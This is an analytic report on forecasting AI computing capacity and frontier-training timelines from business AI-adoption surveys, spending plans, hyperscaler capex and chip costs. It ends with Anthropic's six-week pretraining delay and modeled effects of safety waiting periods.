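If Anthropic stopped paying, its suppliers would still own finished data centers and working chips, and could rent them to someone else, probably for less. The world's computing capacity would change little at first, but Anthropic's own training plans would be disrupted immediately. Unfinished sites would be at greater risk, because developers and lenders have financed them in reliance on Anthropic's promise to pay. Power plants built for a single site would be the hardest to save. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, but its chip leases with Broadcom run for only five, so a gas plant's owner depends on Anthropic being able to pay long after it has replaced today's chips.

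## Using surveys of firms that plan to buy AI

Anthropic and the cloud companies can keep paying for data centers only if other businesses buy enough AI. Surveys of those businesses mostly ask whether they use AI or expect to, but a few recent ones also ask how much they will spend.

### Expected and actual use in the Census survey

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. Every two weeks it contacts 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million. About 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025 (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). Firms report whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it in the next six months, so a forecaster can compare the share that expected to use AI with the share using it six months later.

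| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected within six months | Using AI six months later | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | about 5.7% | −0.9 |
| Start of 2025 | – | about 9% | about 9% | about 0 |
| Mid-November 2025 | 17.3% | about 21.3% | 20.6% | −0.7 |
| November 2025 – January 2026, average | 17.9% | about 22% | 21.1% | −0.9 |
| Early April 2026 | 19.8% | at most about 23% | 24.6% | at least about +1.6 |

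A positive gap means that more firms used AI than had expected to. The February 2024 plan comes from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*. Allen found that use grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies about 5.7% in September 2024. He also reports firms' plans from early 2025, which they had met by the end of June. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, gives the expected rise for November 2025, and the news site JBizNews gives the expected share for November to January. For April 2026, the table uses the top of the range that the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives for all the rounds from December to early May. The actual shares since November 2025 come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

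The gaps look small partly because most firms that expect to use AI already use it. The change in the share is harder to forecast. In February 2024 firms expected the share to rise by 1.2 percentage points, and it rose by about 0.3. In the winter of 2025–26 they expected a rise of about 4 points, and it was a little over 3. In April 2026 they expected at most about 3 points, and the share rose by almost 5. Firms overestimated the first two rises and underestimated the third, so a forecaster couldn't have corrected the error with a fixed ratio.

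The main study of these expectations is *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Tina Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. They found that at first firms adopted AI more slowly than expected, then faster, and more recently at about the expected rate. According to the bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, industries' predictions came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

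An average error of up to 2 points isn't obviously good, because fewer than 10% of firms used AI for most of the period. In 2024, a forecast of no change would have missed by 0.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the firms' own expectations. But in the six months from November 2025, a forecast of no change would have missed by 3.3 points, compared with 0.7 for the firms' expectations. In April 2026, extending the growth since November would have given a forecast of about 23% for October, which is roughly the same as the firms' highest figure and was also too low.

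Highfill and Samuels interpret their results as a learning curve, but say that they need a longer series to confirm it. Their data end in mid-2026, before firms exceeded their April expectations. It is also unclear whether firms were too optimistic at first, because the answer depends on which survey rounds are compared. According to the news site TechInformed, the study found that firms surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. However, the two-week estimates rose 46%, from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024.

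### Did expectations give early warning?

Firms' plans are most useful when they show a change in the pace of AI adoption before it happens. Goldschlag thinks they did this in 2024. The share of firms expecting to use AI began to rise faster in August, while actual use stayed on its old trend until the start of 2025.

*Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* (Poleg) dates the acceleration in actual use to late August 2024, when the trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year. If that is right, expectations and use sped up together, so expectations gave no early warning. But Poleg chose the date that best fitted the data, which makes it exploratory, and a gradual acceleration has no exact date. The 2024 episode is encouraging but doesn't settle whether firms' plans can predict a turning point, and there has been no downturn in AI use to test them on.

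### Two changes in the question

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in "any of its business functions", which include marketing and accounting. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% in September to 17.3% after the change.

Comparing plans from before this change with outcomes from after it would make firms look far too cautious. The last round with the old question covered the two weeks to October 5, 2025, so the plans firms reported after early April 2025, about half a year's worth, have no comparable outcome.

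The question changed again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The share of firms answering yes went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. A dip of 0.4 points is ordinary for this survey; the share fell 1.4 points in February 2026 with no change in wording. The new name seems to have had little effect, but two rounds are too few to rule out a small one.

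### Why the share of firms says little about dollars

Total business spending on AI is a product of three numbers:

spending = number of firms × share using AI × average spending per user

The Census Bureau's question doesn't cover how much firms plan to spend on AI, which varies widely. In March 2026, economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked US executives how much their firms would spend on AI that year. The average was $2,068 per employee, but more than half of the firms planned to spend $200 or less, while the top tenth planned at least $2,800 (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*).

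One company can account for much of the total planned spending in a survey. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) describes a survey of US chief financial officers that covered 734 firms. Its *Internet Appendix* (2026) gives a median planned spend of $35,000 for 2026 and an average of $8.3 million. The average and standard deviation imply that one respondent planned to spend at least $2.8 billion, or 49% of the total for all the firms that answered. (The largest answer can't be smaller than the sum of the squared amounts divided by the sum of the amounts.) If that company cancelled its plan, the sample's total could halve while the share of firms investing in AI barely changed.

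The share also gives a three-employee shop the same weight as a bank. Allen notes that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but provide 56% of jobs. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the share using AI from 18% to about 32%, according to JBizNews. Use among firms with at least 250 employees rose to about 41% by October 2026, compared with 23% among firms with one to four employees.

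Firms that already use AI can also spend much more on it without changing the share of firms that use it. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in one quarter of 2026, while the share of US firms using AI rose by about a tenth, from 21.7% to 23.8%. Anthropic also sells abroad and to consumers, but most of the difference must come from customers buying more. They have plenty of room to do so, since 57% of firms that use AI do so in only one to three business functions (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Allen suggests that a few uses, such as software engineering, might consume enough computing to justify the investment in AI, and calls for more research on what users buy.

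Underestimating AI use by one percentage point leaves out far more money in professional services than in manufacturing, because professional and business services firms planned to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026 and manufacturers nearly $900. In late 2025, professional services and finance firms underestimated how fast their use of AI would grow by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed.

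Payment records come closer to measuring purchases. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses whose transactions the payments company Ramp can see paid for an AI product (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers are not a random sample. This measure, too, counts a business with a $20 subscription the same as one with a $20 million contract.

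### Surveys that ask about planned spending

Several surveys asked executives what they had spent on AI in 2025 and what they planned to spend in 2026. The worldwide survey of 2,360 executives in this table comes from *Survey* (2026), published by WICPA, an accountants' association.

| Survey and measure | 2025 | Planned for 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta Fed, average per employee | $1,358 | $2,068 | +52% |
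| US finance chiefs, average per firm | $5.8 million | $8.3 million | +44% |
| US finance chiefs, median firm | $2,000 | $35,000 | 17 times as much |
| Executives worldwide, share of revenue | 0.8% | 1.7% | about double |

All four figures show a steep planned rise, but its size differs among them. The median is the most misleading because the median firm started from almost no spending.

The Atlanta economists multiplied their average by the number of private-sector employees and estimated that US firms planned to spend about $280 billion on AI in 2026. To limit the influence of extreme answers, they had replaced the largest 1% with a lower value. With the original answers, the average is $3,108 per employee and the total is about $420 billion, which is 50% higher. The question also covered staff training and IT support, so a good part of the money will not go to AI companies or cloud providers.

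In the headline comparison from the finance chiefs' survey, the share of firms investing in AI rises from 58.5% in 2025 to 85.4% in the plans for 2026, but some of that jump may come from the method. The 2025 share includes firms that answered yes when asked whether they had invested, while the 2026 share includes any firm that gave an amount above zero. A manager who forgot a few subscriptions when answering yes or no might still enter $1,000 for next year.

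Little of this spending is capex. Large firms planned to put 54% of their AI budgets into subscriptions, services and training and 13% into hardware. For small firms, the shares were 65% and 7%. Forecasters who look for AI in ordinary companies' capital-spending plans will therefore miss most of it. In a June 2026 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, 83% of firms used AI in their operations. Yet Ngo and Waddell (2026) report in *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* that, among firms whose capital investment had grown, 40% had put none of it into AI and another 30% had put in less than a tenth. Firms planned to put a larger share into AI the following year.

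In a broader survey, the European Central Bank asked leading non-financial companies about investment over the next three years. *The outlook for euro area business investment* (Andersson, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies named technological change as the most important influence on their investment strategies, and expected growth to come mainly from software, databases and other intangible assets. That category includes AI, but the paper gives no separate amount for it.

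*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, including some from the Bank of England's panel of British firms, about their use of AI and its effects. The executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, though nine in ten had seen no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three. Nobody can check those predictions until about 2029. The British government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) covers both current AI spending and planned investment, so repeating that survey could test whether firms' plans predict their spending.

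### Follow-ups of the plans

None of these surveys has yet compared the dollar amounts firms planned to spend on AI with what they actually spent. The 2026 plans will be the first that researchers can check, once firms report their full-year spending.

The evidence that respondents forecast well does not cover AI spending. Baslandze and colleagues compared the finance chiefs' forecasts of sales, prices, wages and unit costs with later results and found a close match. *Firm Data on AI* reports the same for executives' forecasts of sales and employment. Firms have years of experience with their own sales and wages but very little with AI budgets, and many pay by usage for tools whose prices and abilities change within months.

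One follow-up does cover AI, though it measures use rather than spending. In June 2024, 16% of firms in the Richmond Fed's region, which includes Virginia and the Carolinas, had used AI to automate tasks in the previous two years, and 45% expected to do so by 2026. In December 2025, 56% used AI in their operations. Kosakow and Waddell (2026) conclude in *Firms and Artificial Intelligence* that the 2024 expectations were generally accurate and that firms had exceeded them.

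Both conclusions depend on how adoption is measured. Firms' expectation was 11 points too low compared with the 56%. But the 2024 question was about automating tasks, and only about 40% of respondents in December 2025 used AI to automate repetitive ones, which would make the expectation about 5 points too high. The sample had also changed, and the earlier survey defined AI more explicitly. Firms correctly expected adoption to rise a lot in eighteen months, but the data don't support a more exact conclusion.

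### Market forecasts of AI spending

Market-research totals are much larger than any figure in the surveys. In *AI Spending Surges as Economic Uncertainty Grows*, a post on an AI vendor's blog, Bowling (2026) repeats a widely quoted forecast that global AI spending will reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, up 44%.

That is nine times the Atlanta economists' estimate for US firms. Adding the largest technology companies' capital spending, at most $828 billion, to that estimate still leaves more than half of the total unexplained. Foreign firms, consumers and smaller data-center owners must account for some of the rest. The sum also counts some computing twice. A total like this can't show whether customers' spending will cover the cost of the data centers, since it may include both.

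Checking such a forecast against a later edition also requires each edition's figure for the earlier year. Growth of 44% to $2.52 trillion in 2026 implies $1.75 trillion in 2025. If the next edition added a category of devices and put 2025 at $1.95 trillion and 2026 at $2.8 trillion, growth would still be 44%, with no change in what firms spent. A reader who compared the new 2026 figure with the old 2025 one would calculate growth of 60%.

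The final figure for 2026 will also be an estimate, because most companies don't report their AI purchases separately. Forecasters can instead check their predictions against the revenue that companies selling AI report every quarter.

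## From spending plans to computing capacity and frontier training

Revenue helps show whether AI companies can keep spending. Forecasters of AI progress also need to estimate how much computing capacity the spending buys and how much of that capacity goes to training the most capable models. Both estimates add error, and for 2027 their combined error is larger than the likely error in the spending plan.

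### The links in the chain

Four formulas lead from a capex figure to frontier training:

server spending = capex × share spent on servers

new capacity = server spending / server cost per unit of compute

operating capacity = all capacity bought up to one installation lag ago

frontier training compute = operating capacity × share used for frontier training

The unit of compute is again the H100-equivalent. Companies disclose a lot about the start of the chain and almost nothing about the end.

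| Link | What companies disclose | What forecasters have to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | Yearly plans from Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, and one from Microsoft for 2026 | The usual error |
| Share spent on servers | About 60% at Alphabet | Most other companies' shares |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | Very little | Nearly all of it, from chip sales and prices |
| Installation lag | About three months at CoreWeave in May 2025, and weeks by the end of that year | The lag everywhere else |
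| Operating capacity | OpenAI's total power, 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 | The chips behind that power, and most other companies' totals |
| Share used for frontier training | No company gives it | All of it |

The lag between a chip's sale and its operation matters a great deal when purchases grow this fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if the lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. CoreWeave's short installation time may be only part of the lag, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before any cloud company receives the machines.

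Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips. It argues that retirements have only a small effect, because most chips in service are recent.

### What a server dollar buys

The cost of compute depends heavily on whose chips a company uses. Epoch AI's chip sales data include an estimated cost and computing power for each chip model, and the last column shows the cost divided by the computing power.

| Chip | Cost per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Cost per H100-equivalent |
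|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1 | $25,000 |
| Google TPU v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | $13,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

Google and Amazon design their own chips, so they avoid most of the profit margin that Nvidia charges its customers. The table overstates the value of some of the cheaper chips, because peak speed doesn't account for the memory, networking and software that buyers also need. Even so, a company that moved a large part of its orders from Nvidia to its own chips could add far more capacity than its capex growth suggests.

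Compute per dollar also improves in jumps. For Google's and Nvidia's chips together, Epoch AI's data imply that spending rose 2.5-fold between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, while compute rose 2.6-fold. The cost per H100-equivalent fell only from about $25,200 to $24,800 because buyers were still mostly ordering the H100. Epoch AI assigns each chip model a fixed price, so its data can't show discounts or shortages. In 2025, when Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips took over, hyperscaler capex rose about 70% and new compute rose 2.7-fold, a gain of roughly 59% in compute per dollar of capex in one year.

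Over longer periods, performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year on average. The rate is similar for large AI supercomputers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every 13 months. Performance therefore grew 2.5-fold a year and cost 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar rose by about a third a year.

### Why capacity and dollars grow at different rates

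Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold a year during a surge in 2023 (Juniewicz and You 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). There are hints that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

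Hyperscaler capex growth of 70% and a 30% gain in chips per dollar would together multiply new compute by 2.2 each year. The remaining growth could come from the unusually large gain in 2025, from a shift towards cheaper in-house chips, or from buyers other than the hyperscalers. In-house chips can change the total quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of TPU compute between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose about 65%, because each chip was more powerful.

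Capacity would also keep growing for a while if spending stopped growing, though much more slowly. Chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, which took the total to 20 million. If they sold 13 million again in each of the next two years, the total would rise by two-thirds in the first year and by 40% in the second.

Growth in computing capacity also depends on what the chips are used for. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Running a trained model (inference) depends on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it reads the model from memory, and newer chips are much better at both. Epoch AI built the index behind the estimate because raw speed can greatly understate gains in inference (Bogaart, Mantell and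 Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Forecasts of how many agents companies can run in 2027 should therefore use a much higher growth rate than forecasts of raw compute, though neither rate follows directly from capex.

### A projection for 2027

Alphabet is the best company for a worked example because it discloses its server share. The plan figure is a placeholder, the unattributed $300 billion reported in the press. A forecaster can replace it when Alphabet publishes its guidance.

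Cost per H100-equivalent is the difficult input to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or 5 million, and that the world total tripled during 2025. If Google's share was steady, it added about 3.3 million that year. Alphabet's 2025 capex was $91.4 billion. If 60% of that, or $55 billion, went to servers, this implies about $16,500 in server spending per H100-equivalent.

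Adjusting this cost to 2027 means dividing it by 1.69, to account for two years of 30% annual gains, and then raising the result by a quarter for higher component prices. Microsoft's figures implied the same increase for its own hardware in 2026.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan (placeholder) | – | $300 billion |
| Correction from past guidance | × 1.09 | $327 billion |
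| Spending on servers | × 0.60 | $196 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $16,500 / 1.69 × 1.25 | $12,200 |
| Capacity bought in 2027 | $196 billion / $12,200 | 16 million |
| Operating at the end of 2027, one-quarter lag | 5 million + 7.6 million + two-thirds of 16 million | 23 million |

The 7.6 million figure comes from the same calculation for 2026, using Alphabet's October guidance of about $200 billion and a cost of $15,900. Purchases probably rise through 2027, so about a third of that year's chips would arrive in the last quarter and not be running by December. With a lag of two quarters, operating capacity would be about 19 million.

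Broadcom's shipments allow a rough check of the $15,900 figure above. In the third quarter of 2026, 60% of Alphabet's capex was about $31 billion, and Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents, which works out to $15,400 each. The two figures are close partly by luck, because some of those chips go to outside customers and Alphabet also buys from Nvidia.

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

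| Input | Range tried | Capacity bought in 2027 (million) | Share of total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in compute per dollar over two years | 1.3 to 2.5 times | 12.4–24.0 | 44% |
| Realization ratio | 0.77 to 1.22 | 11.4–18.0 | 21% |
| Component prices | Unchanged to 50% higher | 13.4–20.1 | 16% |
| Capacity Google added in 2025 | 20% lower to 20% higher | 12.9–19.3 | 16% |
| Share spent on servers | 55% to 65% | 14.7–17.4 | 3% |

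The low figure for compute per dollar corresponds to no gain in one of the two years, as happened between 2023 and 2024. The high figure corresponds to a repeat of the 2025 gain in both years. If the five errors are independent, the combined range is about 10 to 27 million H100-equivalents. The last column gives each input's share of the combined variance, measured in logarithms.

Compute per dollar is the largest source of uncertainty in the range. Even if Alphabet's capex were known exactly, the range would only narrow to about 10–25 million. Better guidance would therefore help investors estimate Alphabet's cash needs much more than it would help forecasters estimate its computing capacity.

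The range is slightly too wide because the errors are not fully independent. If memory chips become more expensive, Alphabet will probably spend more than planned but get less capacity for each dollar, so total capacity will change less than either change alone would imply.

Another comparison suggests that the center of the range could be too high. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, or $30,000 for servers alone if they make up 60% of the cost. At that starting cost, Alphabet's purchases in 2027 would come to about 9 million H100-equivalents, below the range in this example. Amazon's site is a poor guide to Alphabet's costs, but the gap is large, especially since the site's Trainium2 chips cost only about $6,000 per H100-equivalent.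 Either most of the money goes to networking, power, buildings and the rest of the server, or the estimates of the site's cost and the chips' cost are inconsistent.

A forecaster can also check spending plans against physical supply. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits AI chip production, to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make through 2027. If the hyperscalers' plans together require more chips than that, the extra spending will mostly raise prices.

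### The share that goes to frontier training

Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, calculated from its 1.9 GW of power. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, used slightly under half of the company's total.

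Applying that guess to the Alphabet projection gives DeepMind about 10 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. But the figure covers everything the lab does, including answering users' requests, and nobody outside these companies can say how much of it goes to training.

For now, the largest developers can grow their compute faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its capacity. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's installed compute roughly tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require total AI capex to more than double every year,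 from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

A shortfall in hyperscaler capex therefore has an uncertain effect on frontier training in the next year or two, because OpenAI or Anthropic may outbid other customers and keep growing as long as they can pay. Prices in 2026 suggest that this competition has begun, as the cost of renting a GPU for an hour had risen about 30% by May. Sevilla also found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Some years from now, a similar shortfall would reduce frontier training almost directly.

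Training compute has grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that compute for training frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates growth of four to five times a year for notable models of all kinds since 2010. If fivefold growth continued while chip sales grew 2.5 times a year, the share of chips used for the largest training runs, or the length of those runs, would have to double every year. Data on closed models are thin after early 2025, so growth may already have slowed undetected.

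Large training runs also need many chips close together. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. The record has grown faster than total chip sales because companies have been concentrating new chips at a few sites. A year's delay at one of those sites can matter more for frontier training than a hyperscaler missing its total capex plan by 10%.

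### What a miss does to a timeline

Suppose a company plans for its capacity to grow by a factor of g each year, and it always has only a fraction R of the planned amount. It reaches the planned level late, once growth has made up for the gap:

R × g^delay = 1, so delay = ln(1/R) / ln(g) years

With g = 2.5 and R = 0.8, the delay is 0.223 / 0.916 = 0.24 years, or about three months. The table gives delays in months for other values.

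| Yearly growth | R = 0.9 | R = 0.8 | R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.4 | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| 1.5 times | 3.1 | 6.6 | 20.5 |
| 1.3 times | 4.8 | 10.2 | 31.7 |

At today's growth rate, companies that build half of their planned capacity reach the planned level only nine months late. A disappointing year of capex therefore usually changes an AI forecast less than people expect.

R in this formula is a ratio of capacity. If capacity grows 2.5 times in a year, the chips added that year make up 60% of the year-end total. A 20% shortfall in one year's purchases therefore leaves total capacity only 12% below plan, and the delay is under two months.

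The formula understates the harm when a shortfall repeats. If a company plans to multiply its capacity by 2.5 each year but achieves only 80% of that factor, its capacity doubles each year instead, and the gap widens. It reaches the level planned for three years ahead almost a year late.

Any gap takes longer to close if growth slows. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI internally forecasts data-center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, capacity would have to multiply by 2.5 each year from 1.9 GW in 2025. If OpenAI reached only 80% of the 12 GW, or 9.6 GW, and kept growing at the same rate, it would pass 12 GW around March 2028. With growth of 1.5 times a year, it would pass 12 GW in July 2028. The same cause could easily produce both the shortfall and the slowdown. If lenders stopped funding new sites altogether, OpenAI might never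 reach 12 GW.

The formula could also overstate the harm, because a late data center can catch up completely once it opens, and a developer short of chips will probably cut less valuable work before it cuts its main training run.

### Forecasts of AI progress that start from spending

The METR-linked forecast of when AI agents will manage month-long software tasks, by Whitfill and colleagues, depends directly on OpenAI's spending projection. (METR is an organization that evaluates AI models.) The forecast rests on two assumptions. Task length depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. That efficiency improves through experiments, which also use compute, and improvements get harder to find over time:

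growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth in experimental compute

Here λ measures how much additional experiments speed up discovery, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If training and experiments each take a steady share of research compute, both parts of progress grow in proportion to it. The researchers can then forecast without knowing λ or β:

future growth in task length = past growth in task length × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

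Task length had been doubling every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute had grown at nearly the same rate. In this model, if compute is 20% below plan, tasks are therefore about 20% shorter at any given date, and the delay formula also applies to task length.

The slowdown in OpenAI's projection delays harder milestones more. It pushes back month-long tasks by about four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%. Agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length later than they reach 50%, so more of the progress toward 80% has to happen after growth has slowed.

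To test one part of the theory, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute changes. The theory predicts a straight line between the logarithms of compute and task length, with the same slope in both families. A single slope fit well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, explaining 91% of the variation, or 95% after an adjustment for models trained with too little data for their size. But the test covers only two families, the researchers estimated most task lengths indirectly from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. If the flattening is real, extra compute will produce less progress than the forecast assumes.

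The conversion from dollars to compute is vulnerable to price changes because the forecast assumes that operations per dollar keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate. If hardware prices rose 25% and stayed there, OpenAI could spend exactly what it had projected and get 20% less compute. By the delay formula, this would mean a delay of two or three months while compute is growing quickly, and closer to ten months once growth falls to 1.3 times a year.

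The more serious objection is to Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that compute limits research. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without additional hardware. A version that includes human researchers gives the same answer if staff growth slows along with compute growth. If AI systems instead take over much of the research, progress could continue quickly through a spending slowdown, and companies' capex plans would be less useful for predicting timelines.

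Li and Bye use the supply of chips to forecast how much work AI could do. They estimate that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, or billions using cheaper ones, though slow data-center construction could delay that. Better inference software would raise their estimate even if every spending plan stayed the same.

### When a company changes its plans by choice

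Anthropic showed in November 2026 that a company can delay training without delaying its spending. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, which Anthropic took "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment.

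The announcement does not imply lower spending on compute. Anthropic's minimum payments to cloud companies continue, and Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) found that the company's compute spending had been growing faster than OpenAI's, which was tripling each year. A forecaster who looked only at spending would conclude that the plan was on track.

Starting six weeks late at fourfold yearly growth is equivalent, by the delay formula, to having about 15% less compute than planned. Anthropic probably loses far less than six weeks of progress, though, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a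 slight underestimate.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, because losing six weeks may make Anthropic fall behind its competitors while hardly changing when anyone first builds a dangerous model.

The same group's modeling gives much larger effects for a rule that changes how companies use finished models. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that continuing this wait as AI takes over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes for the industry would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

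Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to study a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Delays add up because each new AI model helps build the next, but they stay modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

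These estimates all come from versions of one model and have wide uncertainty, but they suggest that how a company chooses to use its computers can shift a timeline as much as a large gap between its planned and actual spending. Forecasters can correct capex guidance using past ratios of actual to planned spending, but they have no similar record of planned and actual training dates for correcting Anthropic's January start.
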